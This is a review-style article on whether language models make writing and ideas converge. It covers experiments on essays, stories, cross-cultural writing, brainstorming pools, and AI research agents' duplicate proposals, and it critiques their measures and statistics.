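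A model can make texts more alike in at least three ways. Suppose a class writes essays about rush-hour traffic. If the model supplies *sentences*, the students' different proposals may be worded similarly. If it supplies *content*, many of them may propose a congestion charge. If it supplies an *outline*, every essay may move from the cost of delays to a proposal and then to an objection, whatever the proposal is. Shared content directly reduces the number of distinct concepts across the essays, while shared sentences and outlines need not. An embedding of the full essays would probably reflect all three.

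### Two early experiments

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with OpenAI's GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version tuned with human feedback. When the writer pressed a key, the model suggested five ways to continue the text. Each model wrote about a third of the average essay written with it.

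Another model then reduced every essay to about seven key points, and the researchers compared the points of essays on the same topic using ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score. The average was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It is small, about one more shared word per pair of essays if an essay's key points run to 80 words. When the researchers grouped overlapping points, the share of unique points fell at every setting they tried, including from 94% to 88% at one setting.

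Keystroke logs showed whether the writer or the model had produced each part of the text. The points in InstructGPT's sentences were more alike than those in GPT-3's, while the writers' own points were equally varied with either model. The convergence therefore came mainly from text that InstructGPT inserted, and the writers did not imitate it in their own sentences.

This shows where the convergence occurs, but not whether it is in content or wording, because an inserted sentence adds both. Many of the phrases that recurred with InstructGPT, such as "to focus on animal welfare", echoed the essay question. A summary could keep such a phrase and raise the overlap between essays that make different points. The result also held with a score based on embeddings, so exact repetition of words does not fully explain it.

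In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model supplied story ideas instead of continuing the writer's text. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, the second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to the model. Compared with stories by people working alone, novelty ratings were 5.4% higher with access to one idea and 8.1% higher with access to up to five. Usefulness ratings, which included whether a publisher might develop the story, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher.

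The stories also became more alike. Their average similarity to the mean of the other stories in their group, multiplied by 100, rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one idea from the model and by 0.72 points when they had access to up to five. The paper reports these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among stories by people working alone. That range was 8.1 points and depends on the most and least typical stories in the sample, so the percentages would be smaller if a larger sample included more extreme stories.

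Writers followed the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than stories by people working alone were to randomly chosen GPT-4 ideas on the same topic. Following ideas makes a pool of stories less varied only if the ideas themselves are alike. A follow-up, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), tested this by giving some writers access to 300 story plots generated with ten different personas. The more varied plots reduced the convergence. These writers also had help from a model, so the result suggests that repeated content, rather than assistance itself, is a cause of the convergence.

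### One assistant or two

Kumar and colleagues tested assistants that commented on a text instead of writing it. Each participant had five minutes to write an argumentative essay and five to write a creative piece. One group had no assistant. Each person in the second group had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Each person in the third had both models, in different roles. For example, one model commented on a story's imagination and voice while the other commented on its structure. Comments were at most 50 words.

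The table shows how similar different writers' key points were on the same prompt, measured with embeddings.

| Assistance | Average similarity of key points | Compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One model | 0.748 | p = 0.033 |
| Two models with different roles | 0.737 | p = 0.950 |

Writing with one assistant made the key points slightly more alike, while writing with two left them about as varied as in unaided writing. Text quality rose by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two. Because the assistants gave feedback, the convergence is less likely to come from pasted sentences than in the experiment with InstructGPT. But writers could still ask for material, and one who asked for help with an essay on following the news received a list of arguments.

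The evidence that a second assistant preserves diversity is weaker than it may look from the table. The direct comparison between one model and two had a p-value of 0.065, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The experiment also changed both the number of models and their roles, so a single model that played both roles might have done as well. The one-assistant group included both Claude and GPT users, and its texts might have converged more if everybody had used the same model.

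Attrition is a more serious problem. Of 419 recruits, only 247 passed an attention check and wrote at least 40 words for both tasks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the others were automated accounts. Judging from the reported tests of essay quality, the final groups contained roughly 122 people without an assistant, 66 with one and 59 with two. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, they lost about 13% of the first group and more than half of each of the others. They may instead have assigned more people to work alone, in which case the losses could have been similar across the groups.

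Unequal losses would matter because random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. If an assistant distracted some people so much that they gave up, those who remained might differ from the unaided writers in ways that affect their ideas. The p-values don't account for this, because they measure only how often randomly relabelling the remaining texts would produce such a large difference. Undetected chatbot use in the unaided group could also make the convergence look smaller than it is.

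### Better essays with similar structure

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, studied structure on a larger scale, but no students used a model. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 existing student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college under three prompts. They told the model to improve the essay in the first prompt, to give it a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs in the second, and to rewrite it in the model's own way in the third.

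GPT-5 then scored every essay from 1 to 5 on five structural features. For each feature, the researchers compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting:

$$HI=1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rewritten}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{original}}}$$

A positive value means that the scores moved closer together. At 0.78, for example, rewriting removed 78% of the variance.

| Feature | "Improve" | Structural instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
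|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links between parts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Departure from standard templates | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Depth of argument | 0.47 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| Range of viewpoints | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

The logical links changed most consistently. With the "improve" prompt, the weakest third of essays rose from an average score of 2.09 to 4.07 and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05, mostly because the weak essays improved, which a teacher might welcome.

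The prompt could also reverse the effect. Scores for depth of argument moved closer together under the two general prompts and spread out under the structural one. GPT-5-mini wrote the sentences in all three cases, so the difference must come from the prompts' instructions for handling the argument.

But these scores measure how much of a feature an essay has, and two essays with the same score may have nothing else in common. One essay could defend the electoral college and another attack it, and both could score 3 for argument depth. And if the model added the same counterargument to every essay, their content would become more alike even if the scores for range of viewpoints spread out. The study is good evidence that rewriting makes essays more alike in coherence, but it doesn't test whether they make the same points. Real students might also reject some of the changes, or ask for more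 until little of their own text remains.

### Convergence between cultures

When writers come from different backgrounds, researchers can ask whose habits the texts move toward. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words to continue the text whenever they paused. Suggestions made up about 53% of the Indian participants' texts and 42% of the Americans'.

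The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. This increase is 0.44 standard deviations, larger than the increases within each country (0.26 for India and 0.33 for the United States). The reported significance is less informative, because the test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people.

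Indian writers moved 0.22 standard deviations toward unaided American writing, further than the 0.12 that Americans moved toward unaided Indian writing. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

Much of the convergence may be in wording. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the writer's country from a text's embedding. Suggestions reduced its accuracy from 91% to 84% across all four tasks, and from 83% to 60% for the emails alone, where always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time with suggestions. A request for leave offers little choice of content, so the drop for emails probably reflects stock phrases, such as hoping that a message "finds you well".

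Some details changed too. Without suggestions, Indian participants' descriptions of Diwali mentioned the goddess Laxmi and worship with the family. With suggestions, they tended to describe family gatherings, sweets and gifts in more general terms. A coder would see this convergence by labelling customs, but not by labelling only the choice of festival, which stayed the same.

The evidence that suggestions changed people's main choice is weak. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indian participants who had suggestions chose sushi, and none of the 24 without suggestions did. If suggestions had no effect, all three would still fall in the larger group about one time in five. Christmas was always the first festival suggested, but the share who wrote about it was nearly the same with suggestions (13.9%) as without (12.5%).

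### Sentences, content or outline?

To separate the possible causes, researchers need to vary which part of the work the model does. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) came closest to this. On the first day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second, they used ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three randomly assigned arrangements. The researchers compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. GPT-4o also labelled the stories' genres, which the researchers compared in a similar way.

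| Arrangement | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Students planned; ChatGPT drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Students and ChatGPT shared every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT planned, drafted and edited; students approved | 0.779 | 0.592 |

When students chose the idea and outline themselves, their stories still became more similar, by 0.063, but their genres did not. ChatGPT may have made the prose more uniform without changing what the stories were about. Letting ChatGPT do the planning as well raised similarity by a further 0.069. This second increase is more reliable because it was measured between randomly assigned groups. The first was measured between different days, so practice or fatigue could have contributed.

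Longer lists of genre labels could explain much of the rise in genre similarity. Stories that ChatGPT planned had 4.07 labels on average, compared with 3.45 for stories without AI, and with only nine genres available, longer lists overlap more by chance. If the labels were random, the extra ones alone would raise the similarity by about 0.05, close to the observed 0.06. But stories from the shared arrangement also had more labels (3.76) and their genre similarity did not rise, so the number of labels may not be the whole explanation. Nine genres are also too few to show whether two fantasy stories have the same plot.

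Hosanagar and Ahn's design separates planning from drafting, but it doesn't vary ideas and outlines separately. To isolate the effects of ideas, outlines and phrasing, an experiment could give one group an unordered list of points, a second group section headings without content, and a third group edits to the phrasing of their own finished drafts. Researchers would then need to measure each level separately by labeling the points, comparing their order across texts, and calculating word overlap. Rewriting all the texts in one style before comparing them, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with product descriptions, would remove some of the shared phrasing.

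Access to a model does not always make texts more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. Access raised the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated by 22 percentage points and improved the overall quality rating by 0.34 standard deviations. Average similarity between essays on the same prompt rose by only 0.003, from 0.788, and the increase was not statistically significant.

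How the students used ChatGPT may explain part of this. According to their conversation logs, 56% of those with access asked it to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text. Contractor and Reyes also suggest that essay questions allow many valid answers, but short stories allow at least as many, and they converged in other experiments. A likelier explanation is that the essays had little room to converge. Every student received an introductory reading on the topic, and the unaided essays already had an average similarity of 0.814 to it.

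Stories from mixed groups of people and models can even become more varied over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks of story writers over repeated rounds. Stories in the AI-only network began as the most diverse but became more alike. The mixed network began about as diverse as the human-only one and ended with the most diverse stories. Models that add stories to a shared pool may have a different effect from a model that helps every writer with the same task. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and writers. Their results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a new arrangement will do.

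### Evidence from everyday writing

Outside experiments, people choose whether and how to use a model, and many now let it do most of the writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme prohibited this. The detector classified almost no essays from before ChatGPT's release this way. Essay quality rose after the release, more in grammar, style and clarity than in substance. The study shows how widely convergence could spread, but it measured use, quality and admission, not whether applicants' stories became more alike.

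Field evidence of convergence is strongest for wording. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examines research abstracts for traces of the author's native language. These traces have weakened since language models came into use, and having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened them further. An abstract can lose these traces and still report the same finding. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers on human-computer interaction, cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that models made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

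Writing with a model may make opinions converge more than facts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote alone, with some help from a model, or mostly with a model's text. Extensive use came with a 70% change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. Rephrasing alone would not make the essays' positions converge in this way. Some of the shift could reflect who relies most on a model, since people without a firm opinion may be more willing to let it write the essay.

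## Does brainstorming with a model narrow a group's ideas?

People who ask a model for ideas usually submit ideas that judges rate as more creative, but their combined pool of ideas tends to be more repetitive. Two teams of researchers reached these conclusions from the same data. When people only see a model's ideas among other people's, the pool can become more diverse.

### One dataset, two results

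In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) gave people problems such as choosing a gift for a teenager, repurposing unused items and designing a dining table. Some participants used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), while others used Google or no technology. Each person submitted one idea. Judges scored each idea's originality and appropriateness (how practical, effective and useful it was), and the average of the two was its creativity score. According to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*, the judges included three experts with at least five years' experience in business, product management and consulting.

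Ideas produced with ChatGPT scored 15% higher on average, according to *ChatGPT's Creative Side* (Pett, 2025), an article in Chung's university magazine. ChatGPT users proposed a rotating dining table and a floating one. The model helped most with incremental ideas, which build on existing products, and least with radical ones.

In the reproduction report *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. ChatGPT's advantage ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. They found two minor coding errors and a typographical error, none of which changed the conclusions. They needed the original code because the original paper did not document some of the data cleaning or some reasons for excluding participants. They did not test whether new participants would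 behave the same way.

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) compared the same ideas with one another. Their most striking result came from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared a concept with another idea, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people without ChatGPT was unique.

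The two findings are compatible, because judges who rate each idea on its own do not penalize repetition.

### What the 94% counts

For the toy result, Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) defines a unique concept as a group of one or more ideas that does not overlap with any other idea in the set.

The 94% is the share of ideas that have at least one match, so it does not determine the number of concepts. In a pool of 100 ideas, the 94 matching ideas could all belong to one group, which together with the six unmatched ideas would make seven concepts and an effective number of about 1.4. They could also form 47 separate pairs, which would make 53 concepts and an effective number of about 52. The nine castles suggest that at least one group was large.

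The researchers measured diversity with a Google tool that compares the meanings of texts, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. Differences in writing style may exaggerate the gap between 6% and 100% unique ideas, as they may with other embedding scores. The name that nine people shared is stronger evidence, because they are very unlikely to have invented the same unusual phrase without a common source.

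Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse than those of people working without it in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons apply several similarity measures to the same ideas, so they amount to far fewer than 45 independent tests. One experiment showed no clear drop. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch suggest that its task was so constrained that ideas had little room to vary, with or without ChatGPT.

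Lee and Chung replied in 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues, whose team includes all three reanalysis authors, cite the reply when they acknowledge that the original tasks came from everyday life and that the experiments aimed to assess individual creativity, not group diversity. This affects how much harm the overlap does. If two strangers buy their nieces the same gift, neither niece is worse off, but a company that collects a hundred toy ideas loses a lot if most of them are castles. The objection does not cast doubt on the overlap itself, because one idea from each of many people is suitable data for measuring it.

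### Why the ideas overlap

One likely reason is that people submit what the model gives them. According to Prochazka and colleagues, several of the original analyses found that ChatGPT's ideas received similar ratings whether or not people had modified them. They also ran their own check, using response time as a sign of effort. Among ChatGPT users in one experiment, the correlation between time and creativity was −0.08, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that human effort adds nothing to the creativity of ChatGPT's ideas. That is too strong, because a slow participant may be distracted, and the reported p-value implies a group of only about 90 people, too few to rule out a weak benefit.

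If participants mostly submit ChatGPT's suggestions, their pooled ideas will resemble those collected by asking for one idea in each of many new sessions. Of the methods Terwiesch and colleagues tried with GPT-4o, this produced the least diverse ideas, with a diversity score of 0.452 compared with 0.679 for long lists.

Participants also typed similar prompts, so some of the convergence may come from their habits. One remedy is to vary the prompts, and Knowledge at Wharton quotes Terwiesch as saying that "the cost of varying prompts is low". Another is to let people choose the problem and ask the model only for solutions. Terwiesch and colleagues simulated this by giving GPT-4o 100 student ideas, asking for ten other products that solved the same problem as each idea, and picking one of each ten at random. The resulting pool scored 0.739, closer to the students' 0.773. But the students had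 written their ideas before the experiment, so the simulation does not show whether people working alongside a model would choose problems that are just as varied.

### One person's list and the group's pool

Someone who brainstorms with a model may not notice that the group's ideas are converging. Suppose five residents each ask a chatbot for three ways to cut rush-hour traffic, and each receives a congestion charge, staggered working hours and a new bus lane. Each resident sees three different ideas, but the group's 15 suggestions include only three distinct ideas.

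According to *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), people using ChatGPT in a 2024 study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski generated more ideas than a control group, but different users' ideas tended to be similar.

Kumar and colleagues measured diversity at both levels in an experiment with 460 people. Participants had two minutes to list creative uses for each object, such as a tire or a bottle. For the first three objects, one group worked without help. A second group saw seven uses written by GPT-4o for each object. The third saw seven strategies that GPT-4o wrote based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as substituting or combining parts.

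Seeing the model's ideas had no significant effect on diversity, either within a person's list or across the group. People did not seem to copy much, since they submitted nearly two fewer ideas per object than they saw. The model's ideas also scored about half a point higher than the submitted ones on an automatic five-point measure of originality. People apparently preferred their own ideas even when the model's would have scored higher, which may have kept the group's ideas varied.

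By contrast, the strategies made the ideas within each person's list more alike but left diversity across the group about the same. This can happen if each person concentrates on something different.

### Does the effect last after people stop using the model?

The experiment mainly tested what happens after the help ends. Participants played the video game Snake for a minute and then listed uses for a fourth object without help. People who had seen strategies still produced more similar ideas within their own lists than people who had never had help (p = 0.017). Their ideas were also less original, and the ideas of different people in this group were now more alike. Those who had seen a list of ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group in originality or in the diversity of their own lists.

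This difference makes sense because a strategy such as "combine it with something else" applies to any object, while uses for a tire are little help with a bottle. However, the experiment cannot show that the model was responsible, because no group received strategies written by a person. Teaching everybody the same checklist might narrow their ideas no matter who wrote it. The break was also very short, so the result shows only that the effect lasts at least a few minutes.

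Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer in *When ChatGPT is gone*. They had 61 students complete creative tasks on seven consecutive days. Thirty-one used ChatGPT with GPT-4 from day 2 to day 6, and the other 30 worked alone throughout. Everyone worked without help on days 1 and 7 and in a follow-up on day 30. The table shows the average similarity of the uses students suggested for everyday objects, measured with embeddings.

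| Day | Students without ChatGPT | Students who used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The benefit to creativity disappeared once the students worked without ChatGPT, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the ideas remained more homogeneous. Their evidence for this lasting effect is much weaker than their evidence that ideas converged during use. The gap in homogeneity shrank by about three-quarters on day 7, then doubled by day 30, although a lingering habit should fade with time. The object changed between sessions, which could explain some of the variation. The students may also have kept using ChatGPT between days 7 and 30, in which case the later gap would not measure a lasting effect of the five days.

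Liu and colleagues also plotted the ideas' embeddings on a two-dimensional map and calculated how widely each group's ideas spread. On day 7 the two groups had almost the same standard deviation (0.37 without ChatGPT and 0.38 with it). On day 30 the former ChatGPT users' ideas had a narrower spread, at 0.32 compared with 0.39. With about 30 students in each group, a few people with unusual ideas could produce a difference of that size.

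### Seeing a model's ideas among other people's

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that AI ideas made human ideas more diverse. Their experiment collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers in 48 countries, many of them recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals. For each object, participants ranked six example uses by creativity and then submitted one idea of their own, without prompting a model themselves.

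In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In chains of 20 people, each person's idea became an example for those who followed. In the other conditions, ideas from ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5) replaced a few or many of the human examples. The researchers labelled them as AI ideas for only some participants.

When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's own ideas were more diverse than in the control condition. A diversity measurement from these pools of ideas was higher than one from the control pool about 66% of the time when the AI ideas were labeled and 63% when they were not, where 50% would mean no difference. With few AI examples, diversity increased only slightly without labels and did not increase significantly with them. Creativity scores did not differ between conditions.

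The trend along the chains helps explain this result. In the control condition, the typical distance between ideas, multiplied by 100, fell by 0.39 points with each new participant, or about 7 points over a chain, as people converged on what others had just written. With many AI examples, the change per participant was 0.53 to 0.57 points higher, so diversity held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly reset this convergence.

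A model may not be necessary for that. The AI examples came from outside the chain and replaced recent human ideas, both of which would interrupt copying. Older ideas from other people might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ most in what the model supplied and in what the comparison group did.

| Data | What the model supplied | Comparison group | Diversity across the group |
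|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung, reanalysed | Answers to each person's own prompts | No technology or a web search | Lower in most comparisons |
| Liu and colleagues, days 2–6 | Help on request | Worked alone | Lower |
| Kumar and colleagues, ideas | Seven ready-made uses | Worked alone | No significant change |
| Kumar and colleagues, strategies | Seven ways to find uses | Worked alone | No significant change at first, lower afterward |
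| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Many of the six examples | Saw only other people's ideas | Higher |

The choice of measure probably does not explain the disagreement. The experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Ashkinaze and colleagues used the same five objects, the same type of embedding and the same score, the median distance between pairs of ideas. Yet one found no significant change across the group and the other found an increase. Liu and colleagues used the same type of embedding and a similar task, and found a clear decrease while students were using ChatGPT. The measure matters more for how large an effect appears, as the contrast between 6% and 100% unique toys shows.

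The comparison group is a better explanation for the increase. People who see one another's ideas tend to converge, so a model's ideas can make such a group more diverse. A model can make the ideas of people who work alone more alike, because it gives them a common source. The result from Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore applies best to a shared board where everyone can read earlier suggestions, while the reanalysis applies to people who each consult a chatbot privately before handing in an answer.

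How people use the model may also affect the results. A participant who ranks six examples before writing something new will probably treat them as ideas to build on or avoid, whereas one who has asked ChatGPT for a toy idea already has an answer to submit. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment in the table tested it by comparing the two uses with the same model, task and control group.

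### Do newer models change the result?

The studies by Lee and Chung and by Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Axios reports that the researchers who did the reanalysis found GPT-4's ideas more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's. Later models have come closer to human diversity in some tests. In the student-product task, Terwiesch and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.752 for both Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 0.773 for the students. A pool with equal numbers of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, not significantly lower than the students' score.

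It might therefore help if group members used different models. But these scores come from batches of 100 ideas, and a group whose members each take one suggestion is closer to a set of fresh sessions. Newer models don't reliably produce more varied ideas in that setting. For example, gpt-5.6-sol's first fitness products covered a narrow range.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment comparing two ways of using a model. Native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. AI-generated ideas reduced the diversity of the pool for both groups, while refinement preserved it. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more diversity than the native speakers. This advantage remained when AI refined their ideas but was no longer detectable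 when AI supplied the ideas.

Refinement can still narrow a pool of ideas, though, because the model can add the same feature to many of them. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make each of 100 product ideas bolder, twice. Many of the revised products were scented, and the pool scored 0.575, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4o's ordinary ideas.

The metaphor experiment also found that taking ideas from AI generally raised a writer's own ratings, which gave each writer a reason to do it even though it made the group's ideas less diverse. Non-native speakers who worked in their native language were the exception, because doing so improved both their ratings and the group's diversity.

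## Do AI research agents propose the same projects?

Language models that propose research projects often repeat themselves, but the published rates depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. Proposals are harder to compare than ideas for toys or fitness products because they are long and follow a template (problem, motivation, method, experiments) that makes any two look alike. The important difference between two proposals may be a single step of the method, which only a specialist would notice.

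### Two hundred ideas out of 4,000

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in prompting research, the study of how to word requests to language models. The prompt included ten randomly chosen papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas. The researchers embedded the ideas and discarded any whose cosine similarity to an earlier idea on the same topic exceeded 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 (5%) remained, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model kept writing.

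Si and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting ideas by hand. Having experts compare every pair would have been too expensive. They paid reviewers $25 to assess one idea, and at that price, comparing the roughly eight million pairs on a single topic would cost about $200 million.

In a pool this large, the count is very sensitive to the threshold. Suppose any two ideas have a chance $q$ of exceeding the threshold, independently of other pairs. The expected number of survivors among $N$ ideas is then

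$$S=\frac{1-(1-q)^N}{q}$$

With 4,000 ideas and a $q$ of 1 in 200, 200 ideas (5%) survive. If a stricter threshold lowered $q$ to 1 in 1,000, about 980 would survive. The formula treats real repeats and different methods described in the same template alike, so we can't tell from the 5% how many approaches the model had.

Pool size also affects the share of ideas that survive, as it did for the fitness products. With $q$ still at 1 in 200, 79 ideas in a pool of 100 would survive. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) used the same topics, encoder family and threshold with GPT-4o-mini, but generated only 100 ideas per topic for each method. With a single agent, 69% survived. This is far above the earlier 5%, even though it corresponds to a $q$ of about 1 in 125, which is slightly more repetition.

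Neither figure has a human baseline. The 49 experts in the study by Si and colleagues each wrote one idea on one of the seven topics, and nobody knows how much researchers' ideas would overlap if they wrote 4,000 on a single narrow topic.

### Why novelty scores miss repetition

In the same experiment, expert reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas written by experts. The average scores were 5.62 and 4.86 out of 10, and the reviewers did not know who had written each idea.

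*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains how both results can hold. Like the ratings of the student products, a novelty score compares each candidate with earlier work, not with the other candidates, so a thousand proposals can each score as novel even if they all follow a few templates.

Ding and colleagues therefore call for measures of the whole pool of ideas, such as entropy or coverage, and note that these are rarely reported for idea generators. A system can catch its own repeats by comparing each new idea with those it has already accepted, as the duplicate filter did. This doesn't catch repeats between two laboratories that run the same model separately, because neither sees the other's pool.

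### How models' proposals differ from published research

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences as a human baseline. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it and gave those works' titles and abstracts to nine models, which each proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then gave every human and model idea two labels, each chosen from seven categories. The first label, which is close to a framing, was the kind of gap that motivated the work, such as a missing explanation or an overlooked failure. The second was the kind of method.

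The table converts their entropies into effective numbers.

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of motivations, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The models' ideas are narrower in both motivation and method, especially motivation. A duplicate filter could easily miss this, because two proposals that each "bridge" different literatures may not have similar text.

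Part of the difference between model and human ideas may come from the instructions. The researchers prompted models to identify gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages connecting those papers, while the human authors had no such instruction. The human ideas had also passed peer review, and reviewers may reject proposals that merely combine ideas. The labels seem fairly reliable, since GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the researchers at a kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. But the researchers measured this agreement on 150 published papers, so the model's accuracy in labeling model-written ideas is less certain.

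### What later systems have achieved

Asking a model to criticize and revise its ideas reduces near-duplicates. In experiments by Ueda and colleagues, one round of self-criticism raised the share of ideas left after removing near-duplicates from 69% to 77%, and four rounds raised it to 86%. Using three parallel critics instead of one raised the share to 80%, and adding a fourth brought no further gain. The share was 81% when the proposing agent had a specialist persona, such as a physicist's, and 76% when the critic had it instead. Revision also adds detail, which could push two versions of one approach below the 0.8 similarity threshold, so some of these gains may reflect different wording rather than different ideas.

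Training can also widen the range of ideas a model proposes. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to propose more original research and measured how its ideas were spread across seven research paradigms. The effective number of paradigms rose from about 5.2 to 6.6.

Other systems select for variety after generating ideas. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), ranking a raw pool produced no strong, non-duplicate ideas. Choosing a varied subset and then refining it produced the most such ideas and the lowest duplicate rate. Variety may also improve performance. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its score on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering.

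### Groups of agents

Many research systems have several agents discuss a topic before one of them writes the proposal. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen et al.) tested how the make-up of the group affects the result. The study mainly used DeepSeek-V3 for every group member and ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 machine-learning topics, so each group make-up produced up to 1,000 proposals.

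They scored the proposals with three embedding measures (the Vendi score, mean pairwise distance and distance to the mean) and measured repeated wording with a weighted version of distinct-3. Five doctoral students also judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, and the Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases.

| Group | Members | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Vendi score, average within a topic | Variety of wording |
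|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 0.79 |
| Leader-led | A leader who assigns directions to two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 0.78 |
| Vertical | Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 0.78 |
| Naive | Senior researchers with no separate roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 0.64 |
| Interdisciplinary | Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 0.73 |

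The highest pooled Vendi score is 8.08, although the proposals cover 20 topics and so must contain at least 20 distinct ideas. The score is lower because proposals on different topics still have fairly similar embeddings, so pooled Vendi scores should not be read as counts of ideas.

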